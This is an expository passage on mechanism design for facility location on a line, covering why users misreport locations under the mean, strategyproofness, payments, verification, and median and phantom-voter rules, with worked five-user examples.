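# Placing a facility when users can lie about where they are: truthful mechanisms and what they cost

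## Why would a user lie about where she is?

Facility location is the problem of choosing where to put something that many people will use, such as a clinic, a school or a charging station. Operations researchers treat it as an optimisation problem in which the planner knows where everybody is and looks for the best spot. In the strategic version, which belongs to game theory, the planner has to ask users where they are. Each user cares about her own distance to the facility, not the planner's objective, so she has a reason to lie if a false answer would bring the facility closer.

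The theory grew out of the study of voting. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black considered committees that choose a point on a scale, where each member has one favourite point and likes others less the further they lie from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, credit Black with showing that the median voter's favourite then beats any alternative in a majority vote. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, described all the rules that give voters with these preferences no reason to lie, among those that treat voters alike and never choose a point when another would be better for everyone. Economists in this tradition mostly judged outcomes by yes-or-no properties. Computer scientists measured how good an outcome was, but almost always relied on payments to keep people honest.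 Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, first presented at a conference in 2009, combined the two approaches. They proposed to do without payments, accept a place somewhat worse than the best one, and prove how much worse it can get. Their test case, facility location on a line, is still the standard one.

### The model

There are *n* users on a line, and only user *i* knows her location xᵢ. The planner announces a mechanism, which is a rule that turns any list of reported locations into a place for the facility. Each user then reports a location, true or false, and the planner applies the rule. If the facility is placed at *y*, user *i*'s cost is |y − xᵢ|, the distance from her true location. If the planner opens several facilities, her cost is the distance from her true location to the nearest one. Nobody checks the reports, and no money changes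 hands.

A user's "location" can also be a preference rather than a place on a road. Procaccia and Tennenholtz give the example of a citizen's preferred rate of income tax, and Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*, mention the temperature of a classroom. The planner has no way to observe such preferences.

Why a planner would need to ask users for their physical locations is less obvious. In *Strategic Learning Approach for Deploying UAV-provided Wireless Services*, Xu, Duan and Li (2021) give a practical reason for a drone that hovers over a crowd and relays phone signals. Standard methods of locating phones need continuous help from several base stations. That help is often missing when operators want the drone, because the ground network is congested or has failed, as at a big concert or after a hurricane. It is then easier to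 ask the users, but a user has a reason to lie because she gets a better signal, or uses less transmission power, when the drone is close to her. Xu and colleagues call learning the locations of such selfish users "strategic learning". A town hall that keeps a register of home addresses has less reason to ask, though it can't tell from an address where a driver would like to charge her car.

### Five users and the mean

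Five users are at points 0, 1, 4, 7 and 10 on a road, and the planner announces that the facility will go at the mean of their reported locations. The rule looks fair because it gives every report the same weight. If everyone is honest, the facility goes at 22/5 = 4.4.

The user at 10 is then 5.6 away from the mean. Every unit she adds to her report moves the mean by a fifth of a unit, so she needs to add 28 to close the gap. If she reports 38, the reports sum to 50 and the mean moves to 10, her true location.

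The user at 0 can do the same calculation. The other four reports now add up to 50, so she reports −50 and the mean drops to 0. The user at 10 then reports 88, the user at 0 reports −100, and so on without end. Each user will change her report whenever the mean is not at her own location, because she can always move it there, and the mean cannot be at two different locations.

A planner would reject a report of −50 for a road that begins at 0, so suppose the planner accepts only reports between 0 and 10. The users at the two ends can no longer exaggerate, but the others can. The user at 7 reports 10, and the mean rises to 5. The user at 1 reports 0, which lowers it to 4.8. The user at 4 also reports 0, which lowers it to 4, her own location. Now no user wants to change her report. The reports are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and three of the five are false.

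Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that this pattern is general when voters know one another's preferences. There is always exactly one outcome at which the reports can settle, and every user located elsewhere reports an end of the interval. By their formula, the outcome with five equal users on this road is the median of the five true locations and the fixed points 2, 4, 6 and 8. In order, these nine numbers are 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, so the outcome is 4.

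At that stage a report shows little more than which side of the facility its sender is on. Five users at 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 would end up sending the same reports as the users in the original town, 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and the facility would go in the same place. Nobody in this second town would be more than 1 away from it, while somebody in the original town is 6 away. A planner deciding whether to build a second clinic could not tell the two towns apart from the reports.

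If the interval is bounded, lying can move the facility only so far. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, calculated that in a large population strategic voting pulls the outcome away from the true mean by at most about 21 per cent of the interval's length. They report that the outcome in such a population is the same whether or not voters know each other's preferences. As evidence that people do go to extremes, they cite a French training tax. Each firm may divide its payment among as many schools and training programmes as it likes, so the total allocation is a weighted average of the firms' choices, but a firm typically gives everything to one. That fits the theory, although a small firm might also do it to save paperwork. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Marchese and Montefiori, in which people exaggerated less than the theory predicts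 and the outcome fell between the honest and the strategic one.

### What counts as truthful

The mean fails because a user can gain by lying. The property it lacks is strategyproofness. Write f(x) for the place that the mechanism *f* selects when the users report the list *x*, and x₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone except user *i*. The mechanism is strategyproof if, for every user *i*, every true location xᵢ, every false report x′ᵢ and every x₋ᵢ,

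|f(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − xᵢ| ≤ |f(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − xᵢ|.

The left side is her distance from the facility if she tells the truth, and the right side is her distance if she lies. Under the mean, the left side is 5.6 and the right side is 0 for the user at 10, so the inequality fails. The requirement is strong because the inequality must hold whatever the others report, even if they are lying or confused. A user who faces a strategyproof mechanism can therefore report her true location without guessing what the others will report.

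A planner may also announce a lottery over places, and then there are two ways to read "no user can gain". A mechanism is strategyproof in expectation if the inequality holds for average distances, where E is the average over the planner's own random draw:

E|f(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − xᵢ| ≤ E|f(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − xᵢ|.

A lie may then help her in some draws, but it hurts her at least as much in others. A mechanism is universally strategyproof if it amounts to drawing at random from a set of deterministic strategyproof mechanisms. Even a user who knows how the draw will come out cannot gain by lying to such a mechanism.

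A coin toss shows the difference. On heads the planner builds at the mean of the five reports, and on tails the planner picks one of the five at random and builds there. Suppose the user at 10 reports 38 again. On heads she gains 5.6, because the mean moves to her location. On tails there is one chance in five that the planner picks her report and builds 28 away from her, which adds 5.6 to her average distance. Gain and loss cancel, so her average distance is 5.6 whether she lies or not. No user can do better by lying, because shifting a report by some distance brings the mean closer by at most a fifth of that distance on heads and adds exactly a fifth of it to her average distance on tails. So the rule is strategyproof in expectation. It is not universally strategyproof, because the user at 10 would report 38 if she knew the coin would land heads. Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2022) show in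 *Random Rank* that lotteries mixing the mean with a random pick in this way are strategyproof in expectation exactly when the mean gets at most half of the probability.

If the planner skips the coin toss and always builds at the location reported by a randomly drawn user, the rule becomes universally strategyproof. The drawn user does best by having told the truth, and the other users' reports have no effect. Economists call this rule random dictatorship. Universal strategyproofness is safer in one respect than strategyproofness in expectation, which assumes that users care only about their average distance. A user who dislikes or enjoys risk may weigh the draws differently.

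Users can also collude. A mechanism is group-strategyproof if, for every set *S* of users and every joint misreport by that set, at least one member *i* of *S* ends up no closer to the facility than if all of *S* had been honest:

|f(x) − xᵢ| ≤ |f(x′_S, x₋S) − xᵢ|,

where x′_S stands for the false reports of the set and x₋S for the reports of everyone else. In words, no group can lie together so that all its members gain. A group may consist of one person, so every group-strategyproof mechanism is also strategyproof. A stricter version would also forbid lies that help some members and leave the others as they were, and Procaccia and Tennenholtz note that some of their results fail under it. They defend the weaker version on the ground that, where members cannot pay each other, someone who gains nothing has no reason to join the plot.

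### What counts as a good place

A planner could make lying pointless by ignoring the reports and always building at 0. Ruling out such answers requires a measure of quality, and most authors use one of two. The social cost of a place *y* is the sum of the users' distances from it, SC(y, x) = |y − x₁| + … + |y − xₙ|. The maximum cost, MC(y, x), is the largest of these distances. Social cost suits a planner who cares about total travel, while maximum cost suits one who wants nobody left too far away. Both are always measured from the users' true locations. For the five users, the costs are as follows.

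| Facility at | Social cost | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (lowest social cost) | 16 | 6 |
| 4.4 (mean of honest reports) | 16.4 | 5.6 |
| 5 (lowest maximum cost) | 17 | 5 |
| 10 (mean after the report of 38) | 28 | 10 |

In this example, placing the facility at the mean of the users' true locations gives a social cost within 3 per cent of the lowest possible. A single lie raises it to 1.75 times the lowest.

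One set of locations proves little about a rule, so the theory looks at the worst set. A mechanism has approximation ratio α for the social cost if α is the smallest number for which

SC(f(x), x) ≤ α · min SC(y, x)

holds for every possible list of locations *x*, where the minimum runs over all places *y* the planner could have chosen. A ratio of 1 means that the mechanism always finds the best place, and a ratio of 2 that its social cost is never more than twice the lowest possible. The definition for the maximum cost is the same with MC in place of SC, and for a lottery the left side is an average over the draw.

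The ratio is calculated as if every user reports her true location, which is a reasonable assumption for a strategyproof mechanism but not for the mean. If four users are at 0 and one is at 10, the mean of their true locations is 2. The social cost there is 16, and the lowest possible is 10, so the ratio is 1.6, the worst the mean can do with five honest users. But if the planner accepts any number as a report, the user at 10 can report 50 and bring the facility to her own location. This raises the social cost to 40, four times the lowest possible.

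On a line, the best place for a facility is easy to compute. To minimise the social cost, the planner sorts the locations and takes the middle one; to minimise the maximum cost, the planner takes the point halfway between the two outermost users. Two facilities are hardly more work. As Procaccia and Tennenholtz explain, there are only n − 1 ways to cut the sorted row of users into a left group and a right group, and the planner can try them all, with one facility in the middle of each group. Elsewhere in computer science, an approximation ratio usually measures what is lost because the best solution would take too long to compute. Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Anchoring for Truthfulness*, write that approximation serves here "to overcome incentives, not computational hardness". A ratio above 1 therefore measures what is lost to get honest reports, and faster computers would not lower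 it. For example, the point that minimises the maximum cost for the five users is 5, halfway between 0 and 10. But if the planner announces the halfway point as the rule and accepts any number as a report, the user at 10 reports 20 and the facility goes to 10.

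## What can a planner do to get truthful reports?

The planner's difficulty is common. An auctioneer does not know what an item is worth to each bidder, and a government does not know how much each resident would benefit from a bridge. Economists call the study of rules for such cases mechanism design. In general, each person *i* has private information xᵢ, and the planner's rule turns everyone's reports into a decision *y*. Neither xᵢ nor *y* has to be a location. Person *i* then bears a cost cᵢ(y), which depends on both xᵢ and *y*.

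### Why it is enough to ask for locations

A planner could also hold a vote, take bids or ask questions over several rounds. If such a procedure gives every user an action that is best for her whatever the others do, the revelation principle implies that the planner can get the same outcome by asking users for their locations under a strategyproof rule.

Suppose the planner offers two sites, 0 and 10, and lets the users at 0, 1, 4, 7 and 10 vote. Each does best to vote for the nearer site, and site 0 wins by three votes to two. The planner could instead ask the users where they are and cast each vote for them. A user who lies can then only make the planner cast a vote that she could have cast herself, and she had no use for that vote before. The general proof is the same. Write sᵢ(xᵢ) for the best action of user *i* at xᵢ, and *g* for the rule that turns actions into an outcome. The planner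 announces

f(x) = g(s₁(x₁), …, sₙ(xₙ)).

A false report x′ᵢ replaces a user's best action sᵢ(xᵢ) with sᵢ(x′ᵢ), which she could already have chosen and which was no better. In a weaker version of the principle, a user's best action depends on what she expects the others to do, so honesty is best only if the others are honest too.

Researchers can therefore consider only rules that ask users for their locations directly. If no strategyproof rule of this kind achieves a goal, neither does any other procedure in which each user has a best action whatever the others do.

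This proof does not quite cover the mean on a road from 0 to 10, because each user's best exaggeration depends on where the others are. The planner can still replace the mean with a truthful rule. By Renault and Trannoy's formula, the exaggerated reports bring the facility to the median of the true locations and the points 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the planner announces that median as the rule, the facility goes to the same place, and nobody has a reason to exaggerate. A user to the left of the facility can move it only by reporting a point to its right, which pushes it further away from her. The planner also learns where everybody is. But if users expect the planner to use their reports for a second decision, such as whether to build another clinic, honesty may no longer be best, because the rule then includes that decision too.

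### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

If voters may rank the outcomes in any order and at least three outcomes can win, the only strategyproof rules that don't involve chance are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter always gets her favourite of the outcomes that can win. Gibbard (1973) proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975.

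Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* derives the theorem from an older one by Kenneth Arrow about rules that combine everyone's rankings into a common ranking. Arrow required the common ranking to agree with the voters whenever they all agree, and its order of any two outcomes to depend only on how voters rank those two. With three or more outcomes, only a dictatorship meets both requirements.

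To use this, Nisan first considers a voter who changes her ballot and so changes the winner from *a* to *b*. Under a strategyproof rule, she must have ranked *a* above *b* on the old ballot and *b* above *a* on the new one. Otherwise one of the two ballots would be a profitable lie for a voter whose true ranking was the other. Nisan then uses the voting rule to build a common ranking, comparing two outcomes by moving both to the top of every ballot and seeing which wins. The property of changed ballots guarantees that one of the two wins and that the comparisons form a ranking that meets Arrow's conditions, so there is a dictator.

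A planner can get truthful reports by giving up one of the conditions. With only two outcomes, majority voting is strategyproof, as in the vote between sites 0 and 10. But the winning site has a social cost of 22, while the lowest possible on that road is 16. Lotteries help little. With three or more places, if users may hold any ranking and the planner never wants to choose a place when everyone prefers another, the only strategyproof lotteries are random dictatorships, which pick one user at random, possibly with unequal odds, and choose that user's favorite place.

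Single-peaked preferences relax the condition that users may hold any ranking. Suppose there are three sites, at 0, 5 and 10. A user who wants the facility near her never ranks 5 last, because it lies between the other two, so two of the six possible rankings cannot occur. Those two rankings cause much of the trouble in voting, including a paradox that Condorcet described in 1785. Three voters rank the sites 0, 5, 10; 5, 10, 0; and 10, 0, 5. A majority then prefers 0 to 5, a majority prefers 5 to 10, and a majority prefers 10 to 0. Users on a road cannot produce this cycle, because the last voter ranks 5 at the bottom. When only the other four rankings are possible, choosing the median of the users' favourite sites is strategyproof and has no dictator.

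Procaccia and Tennenholtz point out that Barberà and Peleg proved a version of the theorem for continuous preferences, so it would not be enough for users to find neighbouring places about equally good. A planner also cannot make users' preferences single-peaked, and can only look for problems where they already are. A user who wants a bus stop close by, but not in front of her window, does not have single-peaked preferences, because she has two favourite points, one on each side of her home. Schummer and Vohra (2007), in *Mechanism Design without Money*, examine trading single indivisible goods and matching people with one another, two other kinds of problem in which preferences are restricted enough for good rules to exist.

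### Payments

If the planner can charge users, it can choose the best location and use the payments to remove the incentive to lie. In an auction that William Vickrey proposed, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so she has no reason to bid anything other than the item's value to her.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule extends this to other decisions. It requires that users' costs can be expressed in money and added to their payments. The planner chooses the place y* with the lowest total reported cost and charges user *i*

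pᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ cⱼ(y*) − min Σⱼ≠ᵢ cⱼ(y),

where the minimum runs over all places *y*. The first sum is what the others bear with the facility at y*, and the second is the least they could bear if the planner ignored her. She pays the difference, which is the harm her report does to them.

This payment plus her own cost equals the whole town's cost minus an amount she cannot influence. She therefore wants the place that minimises the town's cost, calculated using her true location, and the planner chooses that place if she tells the truth. This is true whether or not the others are honest.

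Suppose each user's cost is the square of her distance from the facility, so that long trips count for more. The total cost is then lowest at the mean, which is 4.4 for the users at 0, 1, 4, 7 and 10. Without the user at 10, the best location would be 3, the mean of the other four, and their costs would total 9 + 4 + 1 + 16 = 30. With the facility at 4.4, their costs total 37.84. The user at 10 pays the difference, 7.84, and her distance cost is 5.6² = 31.36, so her total is 39.2.

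If she reports 38, the facility goes to her location, but the squared distances for the other four add up to 100 + 81 + 36 + 9 = 226, so she pays 226 − 30 = 196. No other lie helps her. With the facility at *y*, her squared distance plus her payment is (10 − y)² + 4(y − 3)². This is lowest at y = 4.4, where an honest report puts the facility. The full bill for the town is as follows.

| User at | Cost of distance | Payment | Total |
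|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.36 | 4.84 | 24.20 |
| 1 | 11.56 | 2.89 | 14.45 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 6.76 | 1.69 | 8.45 |
| 10 | 31.36 | 7.84 | 39.20 |

The users who live furthest from the facility also pay the most, which a town council might find hard to defend. The planner collects 17.30 but cannot return it in equal shares, because a more extreme report would then increase the amount shared, and users would again have a reason to exaggerate.

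If costs are plain distances, the total is lowest at the median, and for any odd number of users every payment is zero. To prove this, let n = 2k + 1 and number the users from left to right, so that the median is xₖ₊₁. After leaving out any one user, we can pair the leftmost of the remaining 2k with the rightmost, the second from the left with the second from the right, and so on. The distances from a place *y* to the two users in a pair add up to at least the distance between those users, and to exactly that distance if *y* lies between them. A place between the two innermost users lies between the members of every pair, so it minimises the total for all 2k users.

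If the absent user was to the left of the median, the innermost two are xₖ₊₁ and xₖ₊₂. If she was to the right, they are xₖ and xₖ₊₁, and if she was the median user, they are xₖ and xₖ₊₂. In each case xₖ₊₁ is one of the two or lies between them, so the median is still a best place for the others without her. Her report therefore doesn't increase their total distance, and she pays nothing. For example, without the user at 10, the distances of the other four from point 4 add up to 4 + 3 + 0 + 3 = 10, and no place gives them a smaller total.

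A planner who wants the lowest social cost on a line can therefore choose the median and charge nobody, and one can also prove directly that this is strategyproof. With an even number of users, the formula may charge someone. If two users are at 0 and 10 and the planner builds at 0, the user at 0 owes 10. The planner can waive this charge, because always choosing the left of the two middle users is strategyproof without payments.

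The planner minimises the maximum cost by placing the facility halfway between the outermost users. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule does not lead to this point, because it minimises a sum. With a simpler rule, the planner can choose this point and still give users no reason to lie, by charging each user the distance by which her report moves the facility. If the facility is at y with her report and would be at y₀ without it, a user at xᵢ has a total cost of |y − xᵢ| + |y − y₀|, which is never less than the distance from xᵢ to y₀. An honest report achieves this minimum because it puts the facility between xᵢ and y₀. For example, an honest report from the user at 10 moves the facility from 3.5 to 5, so she travels 5 and pays 1.5. If she reports 20, the facility moves to 10, so she travels nothing and pays 6.5, the same total.

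But payments are often ruled out. Procaccia and Tennenholtz, citing Schummer and Vohra, give ethical reasons, for instance in political decisions, and legal ones, as with organ donation. They add that payments over the internet raise security and banking problems. The theory also assumes that a planner knows what a unit of distance is worth in money to each user, and a charge that hardly matters to one user may be a week's food for another. Cheng and Zhou (2015), in *A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games*, also note that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule requires the exact optimum, which takes too long to find in many problems, though not for one facility on a line.

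### Checking reports

If a planner can check every report and punish every liar, users have no incentive to lie. But checks cost money, so planners want to make few of them, and they may not be allowed to punish harshly.

In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) worked out the best compromise for students who report their own exam scores between 0 and 1. The teacher sets a cut-off γ and, without checking, gives the grade γ to everyone who reports γ or less. A student who reports a higher score *t* must retake the exam under supervision with probability (t − γ)/(t + ξ), where −ξ is the lowest grade the teacher may give to a caught liar. If she is lying, her expected grade is exactly γ, which she could have had anyway.

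With γ = 0.5 and ξ = 0, the teacher checks half of the students who report a perfect score. If students caught lying can be given −1, checking a quarter is enough. The drawback is that weak students all get 0.5. Meir and colleagues proved that no other rule can improve on this family in both accuracy and number of checks, provided that honesty is always best and no honest student gets less than she deserves.

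Everybody in that example wants a higher grade, so the teacher knows which reports to suspect. A user on a line may want to move the facility in either direction, but the planner often knows which reports matter. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2015) showed that checking the leftmost and rightmost reports is enough to build halfway between them. If both are true, the planner builds there. If one is false, the planner ignores it and starts again with the remaining users.

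Suppose the user at 10 reports 20. The planner checks her, drops her report and builds halfway between 0 and 7, at 3.5, so she ends up 6.5 away, when she would have been 5 away if she had told the truth. If she reports 5, nobody checks her, but the facility still goes to 3.5. A lie either gets caught or falls between the two outermost honest reports, where it has no effect. Lying therefore has the same effect as not taking part, and a user who takes part honestly can only draw the facility towards herself.

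The penalty is mild, since a liar may still use the facility. For *k* facilities, Fotakis and colleagues propose placing the first at an arbitrary user's reported location and each later one at the reported location farthest from the facilities already placed. If the planner checks these *k* users, reports are honest and the maximum cost is at most twice the lowest possible.

The idea extends to any choice among *m* outcomes, with no restriction on what users want. About (ln m)/ε checks bring the total benefit within a fraction ε of the highest possible, but leave users a small incentive to lie. For 1,000 outcomes and a loss of 10 per cent, that is about 70 checks, whether there are a thousand users or a million. Without checks, no strategyproof lottery can guarantee more than 1/m of the highest total benefit.

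All this assumes that a check reveals for certain whether a report is true. That is reasonable for a home address, because an authority can post a letter there or ask for a certificate, but not for a preference such as someone's ideal classroom temperature.

Checks that catch only large lies are much less useful. Under the mean, a planner who can detect only lies of more than 5 units leaves the user at 10 free to report 15, which moves the facility from 4.4 to 5.4. To stop her, the planner must catch even slight exaggerations to the right, but can ignore reports below 10, which only hurt her. In *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2018) studied this asymmetry more generally, asking which lies a planner must detect to replace the payments that would make a rule truthful. A user close to the point where the decision changes can gain from an arbitrarily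 small lie, so limiting the size of lies does not help, but ruling out all lies in one direction often does. They also found that a planner can safely ignore far fewer lies when a lottery is strategyproof only in expectation than when it is universally strategyproof.

The revelation principle can even fail when checks are partial. Suppose a town wants to give bus passes to residents of zones 2 and 3 but not zone 1, and its clerks notice a false address only if it is two zones off. If the town gives a pass to everyone who reports zone 2 or 3, residents of zone 1 will report zone 2. If it gives passes only to those who report zone 3, residents of zone 2 can falsely report zone 3 and get one, but residents of zone 1 would be caught. The right people then receive passes, but only because residents of zone 2 lie, and no truthful rule gives the same result.

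*Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) credits Green and Laffont with the condition that prevents this. If one type of person can pass for a second, and the second for a third, the first must also be able to pass for the third. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that where the revelation principle fails, finding the planner's best rule is NP-hard, even with two outcomes that everybody values alike. No known method solves large cases of such problems quickly. The difficulty does not arise if users can report anything and a check, though costly, always reveals the truth. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) proves a version of the revelation principle for that case.

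### Accepting a worse place

A planner who can neither charge users nor check their reports can still get truthful ones by accepting a worse location, as Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed. They stress that this works only where reasonable strategyproof rules exist, so users' preferences must be single-peaked or limited in some similar way.

For the five users, the planner can get the facility to the halfway point either by charging 1.5 to the user at 10 and 0.5 to the user at 0, or by verifying where those two users are. Without payments or checks, the planner could use the median, which is strategyproof but increases the farthest user's distance to the facility from 5 to 6.

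The planner can also let some users lie and accept the result. *Strategic Facility Location with Limited Liars* (Gruszecki and Anshelevich, 2026) assumes that only *k* of the *n* users can or will lie, perhaps because the planner has the other addresses on record. The planner has a fixed list of possible sites and picks the one with the lowest total distance to the reported locations. This rule is not strategyproof, so the paper studies its Nash equilibria, the sets of reports in which no single liar can gain by changing her report. If fewer than half of the users are liars, the social cost in every equilibrium is at most (n + 2k)/(n − 2k) times the lowest possible.

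That bound is 1.5 with 10 per cent liars, 2.3 with 20 per cent and 9 with 40 per cent. For comparison, when sites are fixed in advance, the best deterministic strategyproof rule has a ratio of 3 on a line, and on a circular road its ratio grows in proportion to the number of users. The bad equilibria occur because no liar can do better by changing their report alone. On a line, if liars can also change their reports together, the bound on the outcomes that remain stable falls to (n + k)/(n − k), which is 1.67 instead of 3 with 25 per cent liars.

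A planner with a register of addresses knows how large *k* can be. Without one, the planner has to guess how many people will lie. Gruszecki and Anshelevich cite a laboratory experiment in which 61.8 per cent of voters voted for their true preference whatever the voting rule. If the other 38.2 per cent all lied about their locations, the general bound would be about 7.5.

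## Which rules make lying pointless on a line?

Placing the facility at the median user's location minimizes total distance on a line and is strategyproof, so a planner can get truthful reports without increasing that distance. For the users at 0, 1, 4, 7 and 10, the facility goes to 4.

### The median

The user at 10 would like the facility further to the right. Under the mean, she could bring it to her own location by reporting 38. Under the median, that report changes nothing, because two reports are still to the left of 4 and two to the right. She can move the facility only by reporting a point to the left of 4. If she reports 2, the sorted reports are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7, and the facility moves to 2, further from her. The same is true for the user at 7. The users at 0 and 1 can only move the facility to the right, away from them, and the user at 4 already has it at her location.

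Whatever the other users report, truthfully or not, a user can move the median only by reporting a point on the opposite side of it from her true location, and that moves the median away from her. The median is therefore strategyproof.

Groups cannot gain by lying either. Let n = 2k + 1, and suppose a group's lie moves the facility, say left from *m* to *y*. At least k + 1 users are truly at *m* or to its right, and after the lie at least k + 1 reports are at *y* or to its left. These add up to more than *n*, so some user who is truly at *m* or to its right has reported *y* or a point to its left. She has lied, and the facility is now further from her. For example, the users at 7 and 10 can pull the facility to the right only if one of the other three also lies, and anyone who does so ends up further from the facility. Because every group lie that moves the facility harms a member of the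 group, the median is group-strategyproof even in the stricter sense.

The median also minimises the social cost. If the planner moves the facility from 4 to 5, the users at 0, 1 and 4 each travel 1 further and the users at 7 and 10 each travel 1 less, so the total rises from 16 to 17. Any move away from the median adds its full length to the distance for more than half of the users, and saves each of the others at most that much. The median's approximation ratio for the social cost is therefore 1, which means that no rule, truthful or not, can achieve a lower total.

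The proofs of truthfulness use only the order in which a user ranks places. The user at 10 has to prefer 4 to 2, but it doesn't matter by how much. The median therefore stays strategyproof if some users find a kilometre much more tiring than others do.

### Phantom reports

A planner who wants truthful reports but a location other than the users' median can add fixed points to the reports and take the median of the longer list. Economists call these points phantom voters, or phantoms. The points 2, 4, 6 and 8 in Renault and Trannoy's formula are phantoms. A user still cannot gain by lying, because a phantom affects the result just as another user whose report never changes would.

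Moulin proved that, under certain assumptions, every deterministic strategyproof rule is the median of the *n* reports and n − 1 phantoms. He assumed that users may have any single-peaked preferences but report only their favourite points. He also assumed that the planner treats users alike and never builds at one place if another would be better for some users and worse for none. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains that if the planner may violate the last condition, for instance by always building at 5, the family grows to medians with n + 1 phantoms. The survey adds that on single-peaked preferences every strategyproof rule is also group-strategyproof.

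The proof starts from a property that Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, call uncompromisingness. If a user is to the left of the facility, no other report of hers can move it further left, because some single-peaked preference with the same favourite point would make her prefer the new location. If reporting a different point, still to the left of the facility, moved the facility right, a user who is truly at that point would gain by sending the original report. The facility therefore stays where it is as long as her report stays on the same side of it, so the planner can treat her as if she were at the left end of the road.

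The planner can do this with every user, moving those on the left of the facility to the left end and those on the right to the right end. Write αₖ for the place where the planner builds when *k* users report the right end and the other *n* − *k* report the left end. These *n* + 1 places are the phantoms, and they never move left as *k* grows. If the facility is at no user's location and *k* users are to its right, it must be at αₖ. In the list of users and phantoms, *n* − *k* users and *k* phantoms come before αₖ, and *k* users and *n* − *k* phantoms come after it. That makes *n* on each side, so αₖ is the median. If the facility is at a user's location, moving that user to each end in turn gives the same count. If everybody is at one end of the road, the planner must build there, so α₀ and αₙ are the two ends. Removing both doesn't change the median, which leaves *n* − 1 phantoms.

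The first step of this proof needs lopsided preferences, such as those of a user at 4 who prefers 10 to 0. If all users care only about distance, some other rules are also strategyproof, such as the vote between sites 0 and 10, which no set of phantoms can reproduce. But Menon and Larson (2019), in *Mechanism Design for Locating a Facility under Partial Information*, cite a result by Massó and Moreno de Barreda that Moulin's rules are again the only strategyproof ones if the planner treats users alike and can build anywhere on the road.

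With five users there are four phantoms, and the planner can choose among quite different rules by moving them.

| Phantoms | Facility for users at 0, 1, 4, 7, 10 | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| four at 0 | 0 | picks the leftmost report |
| three at 0, one at 10 | 1 | picks the second report from the left |
| two at 0, two at 10 | 4 | picks the median report |
| four at 5 | 5 | builds at 5 unless all users are on one side of it |
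| one at 0, two at 5, one at 10 | 5 | builds at 5 unless at least four users are on one side of it |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 4 | compromises between the reports and evenly spaced points |

With phantoms only at the two ends, the planner can put the facility at any percentile of the reports. For 100 users, 20 phantoms at the left end and 79 at the right end put it at the 80th report from the left. A planner might want this on a road that climbs towards the left. If travelling a kilometre uphill takes four times as much effort as travelling one downhill, the 80th percentile minimises the total effort of getting to the facility.

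Placing phantoms in the middle protects a default site, such as a plot the town already owns. The more phantoms the planner puts there, the larger the majority of users on one side must be to move the facility away. If such a majority exists, the facility moves only as far as the last user needed to form it, counting in from the farthest user. With four phantoms at 5 and users at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, all five users are needed, so the facility goes to 6.

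### Weights and dictators

Sometimes one report stands for several people. If a household of three lives at 10, the planner can count its report three times. The list becomes 0, 1, 4, 7, 10, 10, 10, and the facility goes to 7, which minimises the total distance for all seven people. The household cannot gain by lying about its location, because its three copies move together and can still only push the median away. Jennings and colleagues give the example of shareholders whose votes count in proportion to their shares. But the planner must know the weights from another source. If the household could state its own size, it would have a reason to exaggerate, because claiming five members would move the facility to 10.

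The companies that jointly ran Iran's oil production from 1954 used a weighted percentile. Each year every company named a total output, and the consortium adopted the highest figure that companies with at least 70 per cent of the shares had matched or exceeded. A company that wanted less than this figure could not lower it by naming a smaller one.

If the planner may treat users differently, Moulin's description becomes longer. For every set *S* of users the planner fixes a point β_S in advance, and it builds at

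f(x) = max over all *S* of min(β_S, lowest report in *S*).

The point β_S is how far to the right the members of *S* can move the facility on their own. For the median of five users, β_S is the right end of the road if *S* has at least three members, and otherwise the left end. In a dictatorship, where the facility goes to one fixed user's reported location, β_S is the right end exactly when *S* contains the dictator. Five users form 32 such sets and thirty form over a billion, so a planner announcing a rule needs a shorter description, such as a list of weights.

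Random dictatorship places the facility at the reported location of a user chosen at random. For the five users, its average social cost is (22 + 19 + 16 + 19 + 28)/5 = 20.8, compared with 16 for the median. Chan and colleagues give 2 − 2/n as a bound on the ratio of its average cost to the lowest possible cost, which is 1.6 with five users. Four users at 0 and one at 10 reach this bound, because the lowest possible cost is 10 and random dictatorship averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16. It gives every user the same chance of deciding where the facility goes, but a planner on a line who cares only about total distance has no reason to use it.

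### Squared distances

A planner may think that one trip of 10 kilometres is worse than two trips of 5. If it minimises the sum of squared distances, the long trip counts for 100 and the two short ones for 50 together. The best place is then the mean x̄, and for any other place *y*

Σ(y − xᵢ)² = Σ(x̄ − xᵢ)² + n(y − x̄)².

The last term is the amount added to the sum when the facility is not at the mean. For the five users, the sum is 69.2 at the mean (4.4) and 70 at the median (4), so the median is only about 1 per cent worse.

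In the worst case it is twice as bad. Feldman and Wilf (2011), in *Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective*, proved that the median has a ratio of 2 for this objective and that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a lower one. One can derive the upper bound from the fact that the median *m* minimises total distance:

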